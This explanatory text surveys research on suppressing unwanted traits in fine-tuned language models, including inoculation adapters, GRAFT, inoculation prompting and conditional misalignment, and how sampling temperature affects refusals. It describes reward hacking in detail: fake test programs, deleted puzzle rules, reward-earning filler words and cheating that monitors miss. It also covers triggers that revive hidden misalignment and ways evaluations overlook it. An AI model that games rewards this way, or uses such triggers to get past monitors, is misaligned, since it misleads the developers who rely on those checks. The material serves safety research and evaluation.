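| Qwen3 32B | Advertising products | Emergent misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Llama 3.1 70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Writing in capitals | Hate speech |
| Gemma 2 27B, without chat training | Writing in capitals | Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) |

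Riché and colleagues compared the adapters with four other methods. Inoculation prompting supplies the trait through an instruction instead of an adapter, and KL regularization penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour on neutral text. The other two, preventative steering and concept ablation fine-tuning, change the model's internal signals. Averaged over the nine setups, some version of the adapter method roughly matched or beat each of the others at both keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. But results varied greatly between setups, and the confidence intervals are so wide that the researchers draw no firm conclusions beyond these nine. The comparison was also somewhat tilted against the adapters, because in the four setups on emergent misalignment the researchers reported the best of three versions each of inoculation prompting and preventative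 steering, but used the first version of the adapters they tried.

The plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. In a November 2026 retest on extreme-sports advice, reported in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) found the wanted trait in at most 6% of answers from models trained with an inoculation adapter. Riché and colleagues tried to reduce this trade-off with gates, small trainable parts that turn the frozen adapter up or down for each token. A gated adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one more strongly. In another version, the gate also turned the task adapter down whenever it turned the inoculation adapter up. This version kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed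 data, but it suppressed the unwanted trait only about as well as preventative steering.

An adapter has a clear advantage over inoculation prompting when no instruction can bring out the unwanted trait. The cipher in the table shifts each letter by an amount that depends on its position in the word, and the model couldn't write in it when asked. The training data included 50,000 examples of French, all in this cipher. All three adapter versions produced a model that spoke plain French and didn't reliably use the cipher, whereas inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from using it.

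### Temporary changes to internal signals

The removable part can also be an operation on the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Preventative steering adds a fixed vector v to the activations throughout fine-tuning, so that an activation vector h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength of the addition. Engineers get v by comparing the model's activations when it shows the unwanted trait with those when it doesn't. Like an inoculation adapter, the vector supplies the trait during training, and engineers leave it out at release.

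Concept ablation fine-tuning, by contrast, finds directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept and removes them during training, replacing the activation h with h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q span those directions. The model has to learn its task without using the concept, and the directions are restored at release. With either method, the released model's activations differ from those it had in training.

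In the comparison by Riché and colleagues, preventative steering was one of the two strongest competitors, and it worked in two of the three setups where instructions couldn't bring out the unwanted trait. Concept ablation did worse on average, though the researchers tested a variant that took its directions from the inoculation adapter instead of from a model fine-tuned on the task.

### GRAFT

An inoculation adapter requires examples of the unwanted trait before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the trait may emerge only during training. A common case is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend, for example by editing the test meant to check its program. Developers can use a monitor to flag suspicious attempts and deduct reward for them, but monitors miss some kinds of cheating, and the model may learn those instead.

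GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), which Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, introduced in October 2026, uses the monitor only to decide where learning takes place:

1. Engineers freeze a trained model and add two small sets of neurons to every layer, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter.
2. The model attempts tasks with both adapters attached and receives the normal reward, even for cheating.
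3. If the monitor flags an attempt, the software updates only the forget adapter, at double strength. If not, it updates both.
4. In between, the model attempts other tasks with the forget adapter switched off, and the software updates only the retain adapter. These are anchor updates, and they train the model in the form that users will get.
5. After training, the engineers delete the forget adapter.

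The doubling makes up for the blocked half of the update. Without it, the model would learn less from flagged attempts than from others, as if the monitor had deducted reward.

Ward and colleagues also tried LoRA adapters for this purpose and found that they separated the behaviours less well. Two LoRA adapters on the same table of weights add up, W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If both were full-sized tables, every unflagged attempt would change them identically, and they would come to resemble each other. Separate sets of neurons avoid this problem because they have their own inputs and outputs.

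The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and a number puzzle. Given 44, 19 and 35, for example, the model has to reach 98 using each number once. It writes both a solution and a program to test it, and earns the reward if the solution passes the test. It can cheat by writing a test that accepts anything, by removing the rule that each number must be used once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor caught only the first kind of cheating. Earlier fine-tuning had raised the model's cheating rate to 4.7% so that it would find the hacks more consistently.

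With no countermeasure, the model came to write fake tests in most attempts. With a penalty for flagged attempts, it stopped writing fake tests, but in about 26% of attempts it removed the rule about using each number once. A developer using the same monitor would have seen no cheating.

With GRAFT and both adapters attached, the model wrote fake tests in up to 38% of attempts. After the team deleted the forget adapter, cheating of all kinds fell to 1.6%. On a version of the puzzle that allows no cheating, the final model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

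Deleting half of the added neurons might have reduced cheating wherever in the network the model had learned it. To check this, the team trained a control model with the same two adapters but let every attempt update both, and then deleted one. The control still cheated in about 22% of attempts, so the GRAFT model's near-zero rate depended on the routing. But the control also cheated much less than the model trained with no countermeasure, so routing can't explain the whole reduction. The control solved as many puzzles as the GRAFT model, which means the improvement at solving puzzles didn't depend on routing.

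The experiment suited GRAFT in some ways. Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors for which penalties lead to hidden cheating, but didn't measure how often that happens in practice. Their monitors were simple rules, whereas a developer might use another language model. When they changed the puzzle so that only half of the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

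### Does the trait sit only in the removed part?

If an unwanted behaviour disappears when an adapter is removed, the remaining weights may never have learned it. Or they may have learned it in a form that appears only when the adapter is attached, which would be a kind of conditional misalignment.

Riché and colleagues ran two controls. When they replaced the inoculation adapter with random numbers of the same overall size, the released model turned out much as it would have after ordinary fine-tuning, so attaching just any frozen adapter isn't enough. When they used an adapter that carried an unrelated trait, however, both the wanted and the unwanted trait were weaker in the released model, even though that adapter couldn't have supplied either of them. The researchers suspect that the kept weights had partly learned to show both traits only when that adapter was attached. The matching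 adapter suppressed the unwanted trait significantly more, so this may explain part of its success but not all of it.

Customers can't attach an adapter that the developer has discarded, so a trait that depended on it would normally stay hidden, though a prompt might still bring it out. In three setups, the researchers looked for prompts that revive the trait without asking for it, for example by denying it ("You are not a malicious, evil assistant") or by using some of the same words. They measured how much more each prompt raised the trait after training than before. In the setup about capital letters, prompts that mentioned capitals slightly increased their use, but had done so before training too. The researchers found no new triggers in models trained with the plain adapter, but found several with the version that also turned down the task adapter. An automated search found none in models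 trained with the plain adapter or the simpler gated one. Prompts that openly requested the trait could still bring it out. They also worked, less strongly, on models trained only on clean data, and the researchers think fine-tuning had weakened the models' refusals in general.

The number puzzle is a limited test of this question because fake tests already earned the full reward, so the model never took up the kinds of cheating that the monitor missed. We can't tell from this experiment whether the forget adapter would have learned those kinds if they had appeared.

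Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model in six toy environments, and in some of these it kept cheating in undetected ways throughout training. In one, the model answers questions about colours and earns extra reward for certain filler words. "A banana is indeed yellow" scores higher than "A banana is yellow", and the monitor flags "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but not "indeed". Deleting the forget adapter removed nearly all the cheating in these environments, including kinds the monitor had never flagged. This is good evidence that when the forget adapter learns flagged cheating, it can also take on unflagged cheating.

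But it doesn't always do so. In a similar environment with sums instead of colours, the monitor originally caught "indeed" and missed the other words. When the team swapped these, so that the monitor missed "indeed" and caught the others, the released model cheated about 60% of the time. Before training, about four-fifths of the model's cheating answers had contained "indeed", so the swap probably hid most of the cheating from the monitor. Unflagged attempts update both adapters, and if there are many, the kept weights learn from them directly. A developer who doesn't know what the monitor misses can't predict which of these outcomes to expect.

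Developers can directly check whether removing an adapter also removes the trait by measuring the trait with and without the adapter. When Africa and Holmes did this for GRAFT, removing the forget adapter mostly removed the trait, but on one task a model agreed with users' wrong answers more often without the adapter (53%) than with it (44%).

An experiment with the larger Qwen3-32B shows that the measured effect of removing an adapter can depend heavily on the test prompts. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned the model on recorded attempts at programming tasks, half of which involved cheating, and labelled a fifth of the cheating attempts. They then tested the released model from each method on 99 new tasks. Under ordinary instructions, nearly every method cheated in fewer than about 5% of tasks, including the control without routing, which also solved more tasks honestly than the GRAFT model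 did. When the prompt told the models to cheat, the control did so in about 80% of tasks and the GRAFT model in none. A tester who used only ordinary prompts would have seen no benefit from routing and missed that the control's kept weights could still readily produce cheating. The team trained only one model per method, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be noise.

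Before this training, the model had cheated in about 30% of tasks under the same prompt. GRAFT therefore both kept a new habit out of the remaining weights and made the model less likely to follow this instruction after the adapter was removed. Ward and colleagues note that developers may not want the second effect, since the model was disobeying its user.

### Tests before and after removal

The puzzle-trained model was also used in two other programming tests. Each row below compares the same trained model with and without its forget adapter.

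| Test | Cheating before training | Cheating with both adapters | Cheating after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle | 4.7% | up to 38% | 1.6% |
| LeetCode problems | 11.5% | 39.6% | 9.9% |
| HumanEval problems | 1.4% | 8.7% | 1.2% |

On the LeetCode problems, deleting the adapter changed the cheating rate by about 30 percentage points, so the average total variation distance between the two configurations must be at least about 0.3. Bounds on the released model's cheating rate calculated from the tested rate and this distance are useless here. A developer who published the cheating rate measured with the adapter attached would greatly overstate the cheating that users encounter.

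The error isn't always in that direction. In the task about agreeing with users, removing the adapter made the behaviour slightly more common.

Removal can change a model's abilities too. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 words related to virology into a set of neurons. When they deleted those neurons, the model became much worse at predicting text on dangerous biology, and its predictions of ordinary text worsened at least as much. A short round of further training on ordinary text repaired most of the general damage. The team then trained the model briefly on two documents about dangerous biology to test whether the lost knowledge would return quickly, and this closed most of the gap with the original model on that subject. Its prediction error there remained 0.18 nats per token above the original, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. The repair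 changed the model again, so a safety test run between the deletion and the repair would not have covered the model that a developer would release.

Anchor updates prevent much of this damage during training. Without them, the software never adjusts the retain adapter while that adapter is working alone, and the model may come to depend on the adapter that engineers will delete. In the number puzzle, leaving them out made no significant difference. In two of the six toy environments, leaving them out reduced the released model's performance on the intended task to almost nothing, and in another, performance fell below its starting level.

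Everything the model learns from the anchor tasks stays in the released weights, so if cheating earns reward on those tasks, the released model can learn to cheat. For the puzzle, Ward and colleagues used programming problems that allowed no cheating, but they acknowledge that developers may have trouble finding such tasks. In the toy environments, they used the original tasks and deducted reward for flagged attempts. When fine-tuning on recorded attempts, they used a random 1% of the unlabelled data, some of which showed cheating. They consider this safer than it would be in reinforcement learning, where bad behaviour that earns reward becomes more common in later attempts and is then reinforced again.

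Anchor updates make it more likely that the released model works well, but they are a form of training, so developers still have to test the result. They can start testing before training ends. Ward and colleagues measured the puzzle model throughout training with both adapters, with the retain adapter alone, and with the forget adapter alone. By the end, the cheating appeared only when the forget adapter was attached. Switching an adapter off takes almost no effort, so a developer can track the released form's behaviour during training and still run the full safety tests on the final file.

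Juniper's testers examined the model without its flattery adapter, but they counted only dangerous answers, and the adapter was meant to keep flattery out of the model. To learn whether it worked, they would also have to count flattering answers and include test conversations in which customers ask for praise or insist that they are right about a dose.

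## What happens when an instruction used in training is absent in use?

Instead of using an adapter to supply the flattery, Juniper's engineers could have added an instruction to flatter the customer to every training example, then left it out at release. This method, called inoculation prompting, is simpler than an inoculation adapter because it changes only the text of the training data. But anyone using the released model could type the instruction and might bring the flattery back, which customers couldn't do with a discarded adapter.

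Two teams published the method under the same name in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capitals. Without inoculation, the model picked up both habits. When every training example carried a system prompt asking for Spanish, the finished model answered unrelated questions in English, still often in capitals. When the prompt asked for capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and almost never used capitals. However, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it use capitals less, for reasons the team couldn't explain.

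The team then tried three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and eccentric tastes in art. A single system prompt describing the assistant as malicious greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three. The models still learned the narrow behavior in their training data; for example, the one trained on insecure code wrote insecure code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, asked whether a model can still learn a useful skill this way. They trained a small Qwen model on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculating instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. The team suspects that it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code from these examples. The method also reduced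 three other unwanted behaviours: judging restaurant reviews by an irrelevant detail, agreeing with users' wrong answers in maths, and writing abusive replies on Reddit.

Wording matters a lot. In the maths setting, changing one verb made an instruction far less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that brings out the behaviour most strongly before training. In four cases, this strength correlated with later protection, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, the rule didn't help, because the model had never been trained to follow instructions and didn't cheat when told to.

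### What the model learns from the instruction

Fine-tuning with an instruction s raises p(y | s, x), the probability of the training answer y given s and the request x. Customers send x without s, so their answers are drawn from p(y | x). Training affects this second distribution only indirectly, because both distributions come from the same weights.

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising. As with an inoculation adapter, a model that already predicts Spanish learns little from the Spanish words, so training does little to change its general behaviour. In support, they found that an instruction had to describe the trait to work. An instruction that closely resembled an effective one, but left out the flaw in the code, did nothing to prevent emergent misalignment. In another experiment, they first taught a model that a named character always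 speaks Spanish. Telling the model that it was this character then inoculated it against Spanish, though the same method worked less well with a second character who wrote in capitals.

Another, less welcome explanation is that the model may learn to show the trait only when the instruction is present. Africa and Holmes cite Riché and Warncke (2026), who attribute part of the method's effect to conditioning on any fixed training prompt. This can't be the whole effect, because irrelevant instructions did much worse than relevant ones in the experiments by Wichers and colleagues. But both explanations can apply to the same training run, and testing without the instruction can't distinguish them.

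Both 2025 papers contain signs of such a condition. Tan and colleagues could bring inoculated traits back fairly easily with system prompts. One prompt mentioned only the security of the model's code, yet it made a model inoculated against emergent misalignment give misaligned answers. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation increased the tendency to misbehave on request, and one of the two also became more willing to follow harmful instructions in general.

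Following the advice to pick the strongest instruction may make this worse. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Joseph Bejjani (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights on risky financial advice. The instructions that best prevented misalignment when left out after training were also the ones that most strongly triggered it when put back, with a near-perfect correlation.

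### Reinforcement learning and production use

The 2025 experiments by Tan's and Wichers's teams used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) instead examines reinforcement learning at Anthropic, where models that learned to cheat on their training tasks became misaligned in other ways as a result. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompting cut this misalignment by 75 to 90%. The tests ran without the training instruction and with each test's usual system prompt, so the figure applies to the model as customers would normally use it.

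The reduction is in the misalignment that follows from cheating, which is separate from the cheating itself. Africa and Holmes cite another reinforcement learning study, by Wong and colleagues (2026), in which inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found much the same as Anthropic on the wider misalignment. Models that learned to cheat under an instruction presenting cheating as acceptable scored very similarly on misalignment to models that never learned to cheat.

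Anthropic has used the method on models it released. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, lists it among the measures against reward hacking, as one used in the company's "highest-risk settings". The report also examines misalignment that appears only in some contexts. Anthropic considers its case that the model lacks this kind of misalignment "somewhat weaker" than its case that the model doesn't pursue a bad goal everywhere, because the evidence depends more on which scenarios the testers tried.

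Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes inoculation prompting as a "backup mitigation". Anthropic also checked the tasks for ways to cheat before training and monitored the model's attempts during training. In a test on a set of realistic reward hacks, a key part of the monitoring caught about 90% of them. It missed one because an inoculation prompt had described that hack as permissible. A monitor that receives the same instruction as the model can therefore miss cheating that the instruction permits, so developers who use both measures need to check that the inoculation prompts don't keep the monitor from flagging hacks.

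### Aligned on ordinary questions, misaligned on matched ones

Dubiński and colleagues tested for conditional misalignment after three ways of dealing with bad training data: mixing it with harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. They asked eight open-ended questions commonly used to detect emergent misalignment, both in their ordinary form and with cues from the training data, and usually collected 100 answers to each question.

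In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and its score on a standard test of truthfulness didn't drop. When the researchers moved the same questions to a seaside or fishing setting, misaligned answers appeared. The bad advice was no longer about recipes, so a specific trigger had set off a broad change in behaviour.

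Another experiment mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. The cue was a system prompt telling the model to answer in a code-like format. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o looked aligned on the ordinary questions without this prompt, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned with it. The paired shift, the difference between two configurations tested on the same questions, was therefore about 22 percentage points.

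| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with cues from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three of the questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
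| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

For GPT-4o, cutting the share of insecure code in the training data from 90% to 20% lowered the misalignment rate under the coding-style prompt only from 25.0% to 22.3%, and some misalignment remained when the share was 5%. On some questions, the rate fell as the share of insecure code rose. Training on harmless chats afterwards worked much better, lowering the rate with cues to 0.41%, but that was still about ten times the rate without cues. Most of the remaining misalignment was on two of the eight questions.

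The dataset in the last row of the table resembles inoculation, because its users explain in various ways that they need flawed code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Earlier researchers found no emergent misalignment in models trained on it, but Dubiński and colleagues found some in GPT-4.1 when the questions came with a similar explanation. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

They then tested inoculation prompting itself by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious. Restoring this prompt after training unsurprisingly brought misalignment back, but so did harmless system prompts that asked for truthfulness or directness. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code, so the misalignment came from the inoculated training.

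The most extreme case hid 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual output format, among about 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, models asked their name in that format called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. An inoculating instruction about role-play suppressed this in nine of ten training runs. When the team restored the instruction for those nine models, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Instructions with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back, as did some that shared only a few words with the original.

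A second instruction worked much better. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar wording revived it. Dubiński and colleagues therefore treat the two cases as examples of what can happen, not as a general rule. Even the possibility is awkward for an operator, though, because if Juniper's engineers had inoculated it with an instruction to flatter, a later system prompt that forbids flattery might bring the flattery back.

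### Training on the model's own answers and reasoning

These results seem to conflict with the large reduction in misalignment observed at Anthropic. One difference is that reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model learns from text it has just written. Under an inoculating instruction, the model should already assign high probability to most of that text.

Dubiński and colleagues approximated this with supervised fine-tuning. They told GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions wrongly, then trained GPT-4.1 on either its own answers or Qwen's under the same instruction. They threw out every answer containing a word that began with "a", since a model that copies its own typical output exactly has almost nothing to learn. When they restored the instruction and asked the eight questions, the model trained on its own answers was misaligned 11.6% of the time, compared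 with 21.6% for the model trained on Qwen's. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers also removed the misalignment under similarly worded instructions with a harmless or opposite meaning. In a further experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 improved substantially but Qwen3-32B did not, so the benefit isn't reliable across models.

Reasoning is another difference, since Anthropic's models wrote out their reasoning throughout training. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on Qwen's deliberately wrong trivia answers. With the instruction restored, 18.4% of the model's answers were misaligned when it had trained on answers Qwen produced without reasoning, compared with 3.1% when it had trained on answers with full reasoning traces. The team suggests that the traces work as a longer inoculation, because they give an innocent reason for each wrong answer. But most of the improvement remained when the team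 deleted the reasoning and kept only the empty markers around it, which gave a rate of 6.3%.

Neither change removed the effect, and Dubiński and colleagues did no reinforcement learning. They also suspect that cheating on a programming test is easier to inoculate against than a Nazi persona, because models associate it less strongly with being evil. That is plausible but untested. When MacDiarmid and colleagues added a permissive instruction to recorded attempts and fine-tuned on them, misalignment did appear, especially in tests where the model acts as an agent. This fits the view that training on-policy matters. A direct check would be to restore the training instruction to a model inoculated during reinforcement learning and rerun the misalignment tests.

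### A token that users cannot type

To narrow the triggers, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds a small set of examples that show only the wanted behaviour, under varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted behaviour. A model trained with this stratified method shows less of the unwanted behaviour in normal use and keeps more of the wanted behaviour, but users can still get the unwanted behaviour by asking for it.

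Africa and Holmes built on this in November 2026 by replacing the English instruction with a token that users can't type. A model stores each token in its vocabulary as a row of numbers. They added a new token, froze the rest of the model and trained only the new token's numbers. The training data was about a thousand pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same request, with the unwanted trait in only one of the two answers. The model had to pick, for instance, the answer that contained more of whatever the token named. The new token came to represent the trait, and its numbers take up about 20 kilobytes.

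The researchers then fine-tune the model on the real data. Half of the training pairs are harmful examples, in which the new token is the entire system prompt, and the other half are clean. Before release, the researchers delete the numbers that represent the token. Users can't enter it by typing, because the software that splits text into tokens only produces tokens from the ordinary vocabulary.

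They tested this on three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters and compared it mainly with stratified inoculation in English. Harassment scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Behaviour and model | Test prompt | After the English instruction | After the removable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment from reckless sports advice, Qwen | The English instruction | 32% | 0.1% |
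| Misalignment from reward hacking, Qwen | The English instruction or a close variant | 14.7% | 1.6% |
| Hard-coding answers to tests, OLMo | The English instruction or a close variant | 80.9% | 10.4% |
| Hard-coding answers to tests, Gemma | The English instruction or a close variant | 80.1% | 73.7% |
| Agreeing with wrong answers, Qwen | No request for the behaviour | 17.7% | 27.4% |
| Harassment, Gemma | The English instruction or a close variant | 0.25 | 0.54 |

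The comparison in the first four rows favours the token partly by design, because the models trained with it never saw the English instruction. That is also the purpose of the method, since users then have no known phrase to type. Africa and Holmes also tried 21 kinds of typed prompt, including translations, descriptions of the trait, malicious personas and look-alikes of the token. On sports and finance, none raised the danger score, which runs from 0 to 1, more than 0.02 above the original model's. On medical advice and tastes in art, some prompts brought the trait back.

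The method had a drawback on OLMo, which gave historical background in only 15 to 49% of answers, compared with about 50% after training with the English instruction. Historical background was the wanted trait in these tasks. The method also made no real difference to Gemma's hard-coding, because even before this training Gemma hard-coded almost every time it was asked to.

The method failed on sycophancy and harassment. After training with the token, Qwen agreed with users' wrong answers almost as often as it did with no inoculation (29.8%), even though nobody had typed anything resembling a trigger. The trait had spread into the model's normal behaviour, so cutting off access to the token can't prevent it. In the harassment task, a user who types the English instruction is directly asking the model to be rude. Models trained with the token complied more than those trained with the instruction.

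### Hidden or deleted

Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the trait rather than deleting it. When they put the token's numbers back into a finished model, the trait returned. They also compared the model's internal state under the token with its state under about 1,040 typed prompts. On sports and finance, no typed prompt produced a state close to the one the token produced.

Two control experiments support this explanation. When the researchers left the token untrained, as a copy of an ordinary word, typing that word brought the trait back in Qwen and Gemma. When they gave the token random numbers instead, typing a single letter brought it back in Qwen. All these models had the trait, but they differed in how easily a user could trigger it.

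An attacker who has the model's weights can search for a trigger automatically. Such a search recovered much of the trait in Gemma and none in Qwen. In OLMo, it recovered about half as much of the trait as appeared after the English instruction. Most of the prompts it found were gibberish or openly asked for bad advice, so a filter could probably catch them. Anyone who controls the serving software and has the 20 kilobytes of deleted numbers can also restore the token, and so could an engineer who copied the training vocabulary to the production system by mistake.

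A developer may want to hide what a model has learned rather than delete it. Africa and Holmes give the example of a company that wants to keep knowledge about cyberattacks available to trusted users. Hiding can also preserve more of the wanted behaviour. GRAFT, which deletes the weights that learned the unwanted trait, leaked less than the token method in 11 of 12 comparisons, but on Gemma it kept the wanted trait in 13% of sports answers, compared with 89% for the token method.

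The argument for the ordinary form of inoculation, with an English instruction, is that it lowers the average rate of bad behaviour. If a share q of conversations contains a trigger, that average is (1 − q)u + qc, where u is the rate without a trigger and c the rate with one. For the Hitler persona, c is nearly 100%, about the worst possible. The uninoculated model calls itself Hitler 31% of the time. If u is 1%, the inoculated model would do so less often overall unless more than about 30% of conversations in the unusual format contained a trigger. Most triggers are surely much rarer than that. So inoculation probably lowers the average harm, and Dubiński and colleagues accept that all three methods they tested can be worthwhile.

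The average is a poor estimate of the risk, though, when triggers don't arrive at random. A user who wants the behaviour will search for a trigger. An operator can write one into a system prompt by accident, and then q is 100% for all of that operator's customers. A developer who evaluates an inoculated model without its instruction leaves out the prompts most likely to produce the behaviour, so a clean result doesn't show how the model behaves for those customers.

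The developer wrote the instruction, so it can easily test the model with the instruction restored. It can also try paraphrases, opposite instructions and harmless prompts with similar wording. Some of these prompts would cause bad behaviour in any model, so the developer can run them on the original model, before this training, for comparison. If a prompt brings out the trait only after training, the trait is still present but hidden. If no prompt does, the trait may be gone or the testers may have missed the right words, and more testing can't fully rule out the second possibility.

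Bad examples that slipped into the training data unnoticed are harder to deal with, because nobody knows which cues to try. Dubiński and colleagues suggest broadening the standard tests as far as possible, or using tools that look for odd behaviour based on the structure of the training data. They doubt that broader tests would reliably catch unknown triggers.

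## Do sampling settings and serving conditions change what was measured?

Juniper's testers ran it at temperature 0, and the product team later raised the temperature to 0.8. That change doesn't alter the weights or the prompt, but it can affect how often customers see a dangerous answer and which questions produce one. The model's token probabilities can also vary slightly between servers, so two systems with identical weights and settings may give different answers.

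### Temperature and greedy decoding

At each step, a language model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. A lower temperature widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and a higher one narrows them. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1, so in practice "temperature 0" means greedy decoding: the software always takes the most likely token. At higher temperatures it picks at random, using a number generator that starts from a random seed. The same seed reproduces the same picks as long as the probabilities are identical.

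Suppose the first token of a model's reply to a harmful request determines whether the model refuses or gives a harmful answer. At temperature 1, the model refuses 99% of the time, so the odds of refusal are 99 to 1. At temperature T, the odds become 99^(1/T) to 1. At temperature 1.5, they are about 21.4 to 1, and the model gives the harmful answer about 4.5% of the time.

| Temperature | Chance of a harmful answer in one try | Chance of at least one in 100 independent tries |
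|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.3% | 27% |
| 1 | 1% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 99% |
| 2 | 9.1% | over 99.9% |

If a model might either refuse a request or give a harmful answer, greedy decoding shows only the more likely reply, however often testers repeat the request. It never shows the harmful answer when the probability of refusal is 51%, and always shows it when that probability is 49%. A greedy test therefore measures the share of prompts for which a bad reply is the most likely one, whereas customers who get sampled replies experience the average probability of a bad reply, which can be higher or lower.

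Real refusals involve more than one token, but the first few matter most. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that when one Qwen model refused harmful prompts under greedy decoding, 87 of its 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". On prompts it had refused this way, 43% of its replies at temperature 2 departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of these no longer began like a known refusal.

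### The asymmetry of truncated sampling

With top-p sampling, the software keeps only the most likely tokens, taking just enough for their total probability Z to reach p. It then divides each kept token's probability by Z so that they sum to 1. Since Z is at least p, this makes each kept token at most 1/p times as likely as before.

Over a reply of n tokens, the factors multiply. If a reply y has probability P(y) under full sampling and contains no excluded token, its probability under top-p is

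Q(y) = P(y) / (Z₁Z₂…Zₙ) ≤ P(y) · (1/p)ⁿ

The same limit applies to the total probability of all dangerous replies, so a test with full sampling does bound the failure rate of the truncated system, but only loosely. For p = 0.95 and 100 tokens, the factor is about 169. A test of 3,000 replies with no failures limits the failure rate to 0.1% under full sampling, but only to about 17% under top-p. For 500 tokens, the factor is over 100 billion, so the bound is above 100% and rules nothing out.

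This worst case assumes that the software discards 5% of the probability at every token. When the model is almost certain of the next token, Z is close to 1 and the factor barely grows. If the software discards 5% at only ten of the 100 tokens and almost nothing at the others, the total factor is about 1.7. Testers who can see the token probabilities can calculate the actual factor for each reply they recorded.

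A test with top-p sampling gives no such bound for full sampling, because full sampling can produce replies containing tokens that top-p excludes. With p = 0.95, up to 99.4% of 100-token replies under full sampling could contain at least one of these tokens (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), and the test gives no information about those replies. The test errs on the side of caution for the remaining replies, because truncation only makes them more likely. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, in which the software keeps only one token at each step. A developer who doesn't know which settings customers will choose therefore learns more from testing with full sampling.

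### Measured effects on refusals

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights, using four temperatures from 0 to 1 and five seeds at each. Top-p sampling was off. Another language model labelled each of the 70,080 replies as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of prompts received more than one label across their 20 replies. When only the seed varied, the average share was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

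Much of this instability was between refusing and partly complying. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of prompts with mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The judge, which ran at temperature 1, also added some noise. With Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0, 81 prompts had mixed labels. For nine of them, all five replies were identical, so the mixed labels came from the judge.

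Higher temperatures didn't make these models comply more often on average. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, though Larsen suspects that some replies at that temperature had become incoherent. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger experiment with nine models, six temperatures from 0 to 1 and three levels of numerical precision. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies. In vulnerable models, up to 53.0% of decisions flipped at temperature 1, even when the average success rate of harmful requests changed only modestly.

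In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased the average harmfulness of the Llama-based models but had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones.

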